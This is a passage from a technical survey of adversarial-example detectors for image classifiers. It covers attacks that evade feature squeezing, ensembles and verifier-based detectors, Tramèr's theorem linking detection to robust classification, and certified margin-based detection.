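The median filter was easy to include in the attack as an extra layer, and it gave almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion was 0.205 with a 2 by 2 filter and 0.214 without one. On MNIST, a 5 by 5 filter made the attack easier, reducing the distortion from 1.38 to 0.612.

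Rounding the colours makes an attack harder because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so there is no gradient to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, warn against mistaking this kind of obstacle for real security. He et al. got around it by ignoring the rounding when calculating gradients, then checking after every step whether the rounded image was misclassified. They restarted from several random points and kept the successful image closest to the original. This worked on every image, at a distortion of 3.86 for one-bit colour on MNIST and 0.945 for three-bit colour on CIFAR-10.

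They then attacked the whole detector, following the gradients of the original and filtered branches and keeping only images that passed all the comparisons. They again succeeded on every image, with average distortions of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. A higher detector score indicates a more suspicious image, and the adversarial CIFAR-10 images averaged 0.168, slightly below the 0.225 of the natural originals.

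The MNIST distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to about 43 brightness levels per pixel, well above the point at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would start to notice. That makes it hard to accept He et al.'s description of the changes as very small. The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that He et al.'s attack was not finding the closest examples. An image that passes the whole detector must normally survive rounding too, so it should need at least as much distortion as one that only has to survive rounding, but it needed about a third less.

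Xu and colleagues, who designed feature squeezing, ran the same attack on their final MNIST detector. Its threshold was 0.0029, about a hundredth of the threshold He and colleagues used, and its false-positive rate was 4.0%. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, on 44% when the target was the next class and on 24% when the target was the least likely class. These attacks could change pixels by any amount, and the largest pixel change in an image averaged about 0.8 to 0.9 on the 0-to-1 scale. When Xu and colleagues clipped every change to at most 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, success fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and zero for the targeted ones.

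Success with unlimited changes proves little, since an attacker could then replace the whole picture. But the clipped results are also weak evidence, because the attack minimises L2 distance, which allows large changes to a few pixels, and clipping reduces exactly those changes. An attacker who had to stay within 0.3 would search within that limit from the start.

However, even a better attack might do poorly on MNIST, because one-bit rounding undoes a change of 0.3 to any pixel that is nearly black or nearly white. Colour photographs have many intermediate values, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to how well feature squeezing works on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Xu and colleagues did not run the detector-aware attack on either dataset.

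The detector-aware attack was also far from the strongest available. Sharma and Chen got 91% of MNIST examples aimed at the least likely class past the same detector just by raising κ to 30, compared with 24% for the detector-aware attack. They recommend testing at the highest attack strength that still leaves the images looking similar to the originals.

Xu and colleagues also tried making the detector unpredictable by drawing the rounding cut-off at random from a narrow range around the usual 0.5.

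| Target | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Random rounding, attacker prepares for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The prepared attacker searched for images that worked at three different cut-offs, much as the attack on dropout did. When targeting the least likely class, this attacker did slightly better against random rounding than the original attacker did against fixed rounding. However, the images were more distorted, and Xu and colleagues describe many of them as unrecognisable or suspicious.

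### Running several detectors together

If each detector misses different examples, a defender might do better by running several and rejecting any image that at least one of them flags. He et al. tested this on CIFAR-10 with Gong's binary classifier, Metzen's network on inner layers and Feinman's density score. They used the highest of the three scores as D in the function G and ran the CW attack as before. The average distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, still well under one brightness level per pixel.

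They suspected that this works because examples that fool one detector often fool the others. They tested this by attacking each detector alone and trying the results on all three:

| Attack built against | Passes binary classifier | Passes inner-layer network | Passes density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density score | 21% | 18% | 100% |

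The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Nearly all the examples passed the density score, but that detector had already failed against plain CW examples on CIFAR-10. Only about half the examples transferred between the two neural networks, and examples built against the density score mostly failed on both. Running several detectors would therefore help against an attacker who had prepared for only one of them, but much less against an attacker who includes them all in the search.

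### Alternating between the two goals

Even when every term in a weighted sum has a useful gradient, an attack may use its permitted distortion to push the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still labels the image correctly. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. A different weight might prevent it, but the attacker does not know the right weight in advance, and the best value may change during the search.

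The selective attack needs no weight to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. It is a version of PGD, so it stays within a fixed distance of the original image. Each step tries to fool the classifier if the image does not yet have the target label, and otherwise tries to evade the detector.

The trouble is that the two goals often pull in nearly opposite directions, so each step may undo the one before. Their orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If u is the direction that helps most with the current goal and v the direction that helps most with the other, the step is

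u − (u · v / ‖v‖²) v

For example, take u = (1, 0) and v = (−0.6, 0.8). A step along u gains 1 against the classifier but loses 0.6 against the detector. The corrected step, (0.64, 0.48), gains 0.64 against the classifier and, for small steps, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

Bryniarski and colleagues set each detector to flag a fixed share of natural images, the false positive rate (FPR), and report the share of attacks that succeed, meaning they get the target label and pass the detector. They tested four detectors published at leading conferences. One of them, the honeypot detector, relies on weak spots planted in the classifier during training. Attacks should exploit these weak spots first and so produce a recognisable pattern of activations. The detector's designers had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded.

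On CIFAR-10, with each pixel change limited to 0.01, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time at a false-positive rate of 5%, and the selective attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. The two differed substantially only when the detector rejected half of all natural images. The orthogonal attack then still succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the selective attack. The 93% figure comes from the paper's table, but its text gives a figure above 99.9%. Against plain FGSM, the same detector had an AUC of 0.994.

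Bryniarski and colleagues state that they reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero for all four detectors and kept the detection AUC below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing.

### Plain CW as a first test, and the designer's own attack

Plain CW examples remain a useful first test because they need no new code and can rule a detector out. But a good result against them is no longer strong evidence that a detector works. Feature squeezing caught every plain L2 CW example in its designers' MNIST tests, but an attack that took it into account succeeded on 68% of images. Carlini and Wagner ask designers to also build a function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector, then minimise it with a strong iterative attack. For defences that rely on secrecy, they recommend attacking a copy and transferring the resulting images to the original.

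Many designers now run such attacks themselves, but their results are also weak evidence. An attack may fail because the detector is strong or because the attack is poor, and the success rate alone is not enough to determine which. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

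The noise test was among the defences they broke. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) had already described a way to bypass it, five months after Roth and colleagues published it. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, later attackers blamed the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all.

There is a way to check the attack itself. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant an adversarial example near each test image and see whether the designer's attack finds it:

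1. Take random points close to the image and random points on the edge of the permitted range.
2. Keep the classifier's inner layers, but train a new final layer to give the two groups different labels. Every edge point is now an adversarial example.
3. If there is a detector, use only edge points that it accepts.
4. Run the designer's attack on the modified system. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of images.

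An attack that ignores the detector might pass this test by luck if the detector rarely rejects anything in the modified system. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore require the attack to also pass an inverted version of the test, in which it must find an example that the detector flags.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published evaluations, including three of detectors with a false-positive rate of 5%. Eleven evaluations failed, including all three of detectors. One of these detectors, which analyses activations from the classifier's earlier layers, had a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The original attack did not take the detector into account, and it found the planted examples for only 26% of images in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that imitates the activations of a natural image. The new attack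 scored 99% on the test and reduced the detector's robust accuracy to below 12%.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is good enough. Two flawed evaluations passed, one of them because the attack worked but its users had given it the wrong labels. Failing is more informative, since it shows that the attack missed an example known to exist. Even the orthogonal attack on the honeypot detector fell short of the pass mark, so a stronger attack on that detector may exist.

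### Training a detector on attacks against itself

A defender can also include detector-aware attacks in the detector's training. Training alternates between searching for images that get past the current detector and updating the detector to catch them. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a minimax game and uses PGD for the search.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, apply the idea to a second classifier, which they call a verifier. It starts as a copy of the original classifier and then trains on images that fool the original. The detector's score is

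A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the label that the original classifier chose)

If the original classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9. The threshold for each label is the score that 5% of natural images with that label exceed.

The training images come from a PGD attack that tries to make the original classifier give a chosen wrong label, stop the verifier from giving the true label, and make the original classifier's activations resemble those of natural images from the wrong class. To match the activations, the attack uses "activation signatures", lists of up to 256 activations per class that best distinguish natural images from attacked ones. The verifier learns to give the training images their true labels. After training, the detector no longer needs the signatures.

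Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector with attacks on the classifier and verifier together, counting only images that the classifier gave the target label. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and a CW-style attack could change the whole image by an L2 distance of up to 3.0. The rates below are averages over three training runs, each with 1,000 adversarial examples per attack. STL-10 consists of larger photographs in ten classes.

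| Dataset | Attack | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L-infinity | 21.5% | 38.8% | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10 | CW, L2 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.645 |
| SVHN | PGD, L-infinity | 24.8% | 41.7% | 0.808 |
| SVHN | CW, L2 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.715 |
| STL-10 | PGD, L-infinity | 29.0% | 46.9% | 0.799 |
| STL-10 | CW, L2 | 47.2% | 62.0% | 0.879 |

The new detector improves on simpler ones against PGD. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, by targeting each detector's own score. At an FPR of 5%, none caught more than 2.4% of PGD examples on any of the three datasets. The new detector still misses more than half of PGD examples at that FPR, and more than two-thirds at 1%. It did about equally well against auto-PGD, which it was not trained on, but auto-PGD is closely related to PGD, so this is weak evidence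 of how it would perform against unfamiliar attacks.

The detector performs very poorly against CW attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At a threshold that flags 5% of natural images, it flags fewer than 3% of CW examples, so it flags attacked images less often than natural ones. This failure is not obvious from the AUC on CIFAR-10, which is 0.645, above the 0.5 of random guessing. Training used only L-infinity attacks, and the protection evidently did not carry over to L2 attacks.

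On STL-10 the detector does much better against CW than against PGD. The distance limit probably explains much of this pattern, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far call dataset-dependent. An L2 distance of 3.0 is equivalent to about 14 brightness levels per pixel in a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image, but fewer than five in an STL-10 image, which measures 96 by 96 pixels. PGD could change every pixel by eight levels on all three datasets. CW was therefore allowed larger changes than PGD on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and smaller ones on STL-10. A limit of 3.0 is also high for CIFAR-10, where passing the dropout detector took a distance of 1.1, so the detector might catch more CW examples under a tighter limit.

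The activation signatures seem to help accuracy on natural images more than detection. Removing them raised the AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.791 to 0.832 and reduced the share of attacks that got through from 57% to 51%. Nearly all the detection benefit comes from training on detector-aware attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out that training, the AUC in a CIFAR-10 test fell from 0.817 to 0.010 and 99.8% of attacks got through. They designed all these attacks themselves, so the detection rates are upper limits that a better attack could lower.

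## What theory and formal guarantees say about detection

Experiments cover only the attacks someone has tried, while a proof can cover every attack that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has invented yet. However, the assumptions may not hold in practice.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, a detector can handle changes to an input at most twice as large as those a robust classifier can handle.

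The proof concerns a classifier and detector working together. This system is robust on a natural image at distance e if it accepts the image and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance e. The requirement to accept the natural image rules out a detector that rejects everything.

Suppose the system is robust at distance e on 90% of natural images. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance e/2 on at least 90% of natural images. The new classifier has two steps:

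1. Run the system on the input. If the system accepts it, return the system's label.
2. If the system rejects it, search all points within e/2 of the input for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that point.

Let x be the natural image and x̂ the altered version, at most e/2 away. The search always finds something, because x itself is within e/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. It may find some other accepted point x′ first, but x′ cannot be far from x:

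d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e

The system correctly labels every point it accepts within e of x, so x′ has the right label. For the same reason, x̂ has the right label if the system accepts it in the first step.

For example, suppose an image has a single pixel of brightness 100 and a system is robust to changes of 8. If an attacker raises the pixel to 103, the search covers 99 to 107, which includes the original and stays within 8 of it. If the attacker raises the pixel to 106, the search covers 102 to 110. This range excludes the original and includes 109 and 110, where the system may accept a wrong label. The same rule applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

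Nobody could run this classifier on real images, because it would have to search every point around each image, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. But it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that today's robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing time. Classifiers trained against attacks on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but they make errors on new ones. So even a slow classifier far more robust than the best existing ones would be a major surprise. Tramèr concedes that this is evidence rather than proof, since nobody knows whether unlimited computing time would help.

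The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at distance e/2 gives a detector that is robust at distance e. The detector rejects an input if any point within e/2 of it has a different label. Natural images on which the classifier is robust pass this test. If such an image is altered by up to e, the midpoint between the original and the altered version is within e/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly. If the classifier mislabels the altered version, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the altered version. Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof needs a midpoint. One always exists for L2 and L-infinity, but not for L0. The detector also rejects every natural image on which the classifier isn't robust.

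Some limits on robust classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. If no classifier can be robust at distance e on some task, no detector can be robust at distance 2e. Tramèr's text gives the detector's distance as e/2, but only 2e follows from the theorem.

### Checking a published detection rate

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a detection claim is believable. Tramèr first turns the published rates into a robust error:

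robust error ≤ FPR + (1 − TPR) + the classifier's ordinary error

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks of up to 16/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, with an FPR of 5%, and is paired with a classifier that is 95% accurate. Their combined robust error is at most 15%. If these rates held for every possible attack, the theorem would imply that a classifier exists with at least 85% robust accuracy at 8/255. In April 2026, the best accuracy at that distance on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, was 73.71%. That classifier also trained on 300 million synthetic images, so the implied improvement would be even larger for a detector trained only on the 50,000 ordinary ones.

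Some recent results fail this test by a wide margin. NeuroTrace missed 0.5% of PGD examples with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and flagged 4% of natural images. Combined with a 90% accurate classifier, those rates would imply 85.5% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.15 per pixel (about 38/255), nearly five times the limit that RobustBench uses. It is far more likely that a stronger attack would get past the detector than that this robustness is real.

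Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table includes eight of the 14:

| Detector | Dataset | Distance in the claim | Robust accuracy implied at half the distance | Best classifier at half the distance, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
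| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Invariant checking (NIC) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

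Classifiers have improved since 2021, but not enough to make the Mahalanobis claim plausible. The claim implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the best classifier on RobustBench has only 73.71% at the smaller distance of 8/255.

The noise test is one of the two detectors that pass because their claims are modest enough to be possible, but other researchers later broke it.

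Tramèr treats results against a fixed set of attacks as estimates of the worst case. That is fair if the designers present their detector as a general defence, but a designer who claims only to catch attacks that ignore the detector does not contradict the theorem. Detecting plain CW examples could be easy even if detecting all adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them. On MNIST, the detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017 did catch plain CW examples.

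Some detection claims are impossible simply because the attacker is allowed to change an image enough to turn it into a real image of another class. In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues reported catching at least 95% of detector-aware attacks on MNIST, at an FPR of up to 20%, with L2 changes of up to 8.9. A change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can usually replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no detector can flag the 8 without also flagging natural images.

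Defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed robust accuracy that Tramèr found was 39% at 4/255 for a classifier and 37% at 8/255 for a system with a detector. Tramèr considers this comparison less telling because unlimited computing time would obviously help to prove guarantees.

### Why a CW detection rate needs a distance limit

The theorem requires a fixed distance e, but a CW attack moves each image as far as needed to change the classifier's output. A CW detection rate, such as the prime-quantization detector's 96.33%, therefore covers examples at many distances. The average distortion is not a valid value for e, because some examples lie beyond it.

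Counting only the missed examples within a chosen distance e would still leave most of the permitted changes untested. At κ = 0, the CW attack stops at the decision boundary, and a detector that flags images near the boundary will catch that example. An image twice as far from the original might still be within e and evade the detector. To estimate the robust error at distance e, the tester has to search within e for the image most likely to get past both the classifier and the detector.

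The proof also depends on the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances satisfy this rule, but the usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, does not.

### Using the CW attack as a detector

A CW example at κ = 0 is close to the boundary, so a second CW attack can change its label again with only a tiny perturbation, while a natural image usually needs a larger one. Rottmann, Peyron and colleagues (2020) use this difference in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*. They run a CW attack on every incoming image and flag the image if the attack succeeds with a very small perturbation. Tramèr's detector is similar in that it rejects an input if a point with a different label is too close.

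The 2020 paper outlined a proof that the method works perfectly in the limit, and Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2023) published a journal version under the same title with the details. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The classifier's logits are piecewise linear, as they are in networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.
- The first attack minimises L2 distance at κ = 0, gives a sufficiently high weight to changing the label, and succeeds.
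- The first attack's steps shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that it doesn't stop early.
- The second attack starts close enough to the first one's end point that only the linear pieces meeting at that point matter. It takes small steps and stops as soon as the label changes.

Under these assumptions, the first attack converges to a point on the boundary. If it ends within a distance r of that point, the second attack never goes further than 3r from the point, so it moves the image by at most 4r. As the first attack runs for longer, r approaches zero, and so does the distance that the second attack moves the image. Natural images almost never lie on the boundary, so the distance that the second attack moves them does not shrink. The AUC therefore approaches 1.

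The theorem doesn't say how many iterations are needed to reach a particular AUC, so the practical evidence comes from experiments. In the paper's results, the highest AUC, 0.9973, comes from a test that paired the L0 and L-infinity attacks, although the introduction attributes it to the L2 attack on ImageNet. When both attacks used L2, as in the theorem, the AUC was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.960 on ImageNet.

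| CIFAR-10, same distance for both attacks | CW examples caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 96.3% | 4.2% |
| L-infinity | 98.4% | 16.3% |
| L0 | 94.5% | 15.2% |

The L2 row comes from 5,000 natural and 5,000 attacked images, far more than in most detector tests. If the distances followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 88% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rottmann and colleagues chose the threshold on the same images they used to measure the rates, which makes the rates slightly optimistic. They report 16 false alarms in their text but 208 in their table, and their reported accuracy matches the table.

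The second attack usually restores the original label as well, as it did for 4,997 of the 5,000 L2 examples on CIFAR-10 and 486 of 500 on ImageNet. The disadvantage is the computation required, because the defender has to run an optimisation on every input. Rottmann and colleagues therefore cut their CIFAR-10 test of the L-infinity attack to 1,000 images of each kind.

The detector works only against attacks that stop as soon as they succeed, so a higher κ would undermine it. In the four-pixel model, the natural image is 0.2 from the boundary. A CW example at κ = 0 is on the boundary, so a second attack barely has to change it. At κ = 1, the example is 0.2 past the boundary, and the detector cannot distinguish it from the natural image. The FGSM example, with its lead of 1.7, is 0.34 past the boundary, farther than the natural image, so the detector would miss it too.

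In the linear model, evading this detector roughly doubles the distortion an attack needs. On CIFAR-10, doubling the average untargeted CW distortion of 0.17 gives 0.34, still less than two brightness levels per pixel. An attacker who knows the detector could make this larger change by raising κ, without designing a new loss. The 2023 version includes a caveat that an attacker may be able to bypass the method.

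### Guaranteed detection within a distance limit

A higher κ helps an attacker only if the distortion limit allows the larger change to the input that it requires. If the defender knows how quickly the classifier's outputs can change, a limit on distortion also limits how far a wrong label's score can exceed the others. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this limit to build a detector with a guarantee in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*.

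A classifier has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the list of logits by more than L times that distance. Let q be the margin, the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. Before an attack, the true class leads the eventual wrong class by at least q(x). Afterwards, the wrong class leads by at least q(x̂). The difference between the two logits must therefore change by at least q(x) + q(x̂). With L2 distance, it can change by at most √2 · L times the distortion, so

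q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖ − q(x)

The defender chooses a limit ε for the distortion but never sees the original image x. Since q(x) can't be negative, the defender can assume that it is zero and flag every input whose margin is below √2 · L · ε, which is about 0.42 when L = 1 and ε = 0.3. This rule catches every successful attack within the limit, whatever method produced it and whether or not the attacker knows the detector. It also flags every natural image with a margin that small.

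The full guarantee requires a known bound on L for the whole network. Bounds for ordinary networks are too loose to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues used SortNet, a network designed to have L = 1. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every attack but flagged 10.5% of natural images at a limit of 0.1 and 95% at 1.0.

They also report that a simpler rule, which flags images whose guaranteed radius is below ε, raises about twice as many false alarms on SortNet at limits of 0.1 and 0.3. This is puzzling because their formula sets the guaranteed radius at q/(√2 · L), so the two rules should flag exactly the same images. The tests may have used different constants.

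For ordinary classifiers, Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each input. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step attack on the input z, within distance ε, to get a second image z′. It then flags z if

q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε, where L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

Here q(z′) is the lead that z's label has at z′, and it is negative if the label has changed. Substituting L′ makes the right-hand side q(z) − q(z′), so the test reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore flags an image if its own short attack can change the label within distance ε, which makes it a version of the Wuppertal detector with the threshold fixed at ε.

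The detector catches nearly every attack within the limit because the natural original is within ε of the attacked image and has a different label, so a perfect search would always succeed. It raises false alarms because it also flags every natural image whose label the short attack can change.

| Dataset and classifier | FPR at limit 0.1 | FPR at limit 0.3 | FPR at limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SortNet, full guarantee | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% |
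| CIFAR-10, SortNet, estimated L | 9.3% | 21.3% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, estimated L | 29.5% | 74.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, estimated L | 9.0% | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, estimated L | 2.8% | 6.5% | 14.0% |

The detection rate was at least 97% in every row. But the limits are small compared with the changes that CW attacks make. In the original CIFAR-10 tests, those changes averaged 0.33 for a random target and 0.51 for the hardest one. To cover changes that large on VGG16, an ordinary network, a detector must reject at least three-quarters of natural images. On MNIST, where CW changes averaged about 2 in the 2017 re-tests, the FPR was 47% at a limit of 2.0.

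A more robust classifier makes the detector more usable, as Tramèr's converse would suggest. When Zhang and colleagues trained VGG16 against PGD, the false-positive rate of their more elaborate detector at a limit of 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, with a detection rate of at least 99%.

With an estimated L, the guarantee covers only some of the attacks. In tests on VGG16, the simpler detector caught every attacked image, but the guarantee covered only 63% to 83% of them, depending on the limit. Coverage depends on the margin of the original image, before the attack. A tester has the originals and can calculate the share covered, but a defender who receives a suspicious image doesn't have the original and can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

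Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that makes the wrong label's margin as large as possible within the limit. None of these attacks got past either detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. This is the right attack against the fully guaranteed version, which uses only the margin. It did not search for images on which the defender's ten-step search fails, as a better attack on the versions with an estimated L would.

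Zhang and colleagues make no claim about attackers who exceed the chosen limit. The defender can raise the limit, but only by accepting more false alarms. The fully guaranteed detector rejects 95% of natural images at a limit of 1.0, which is slightly below the 1.1 needed to get past the dropout detector on CIFAR-10.
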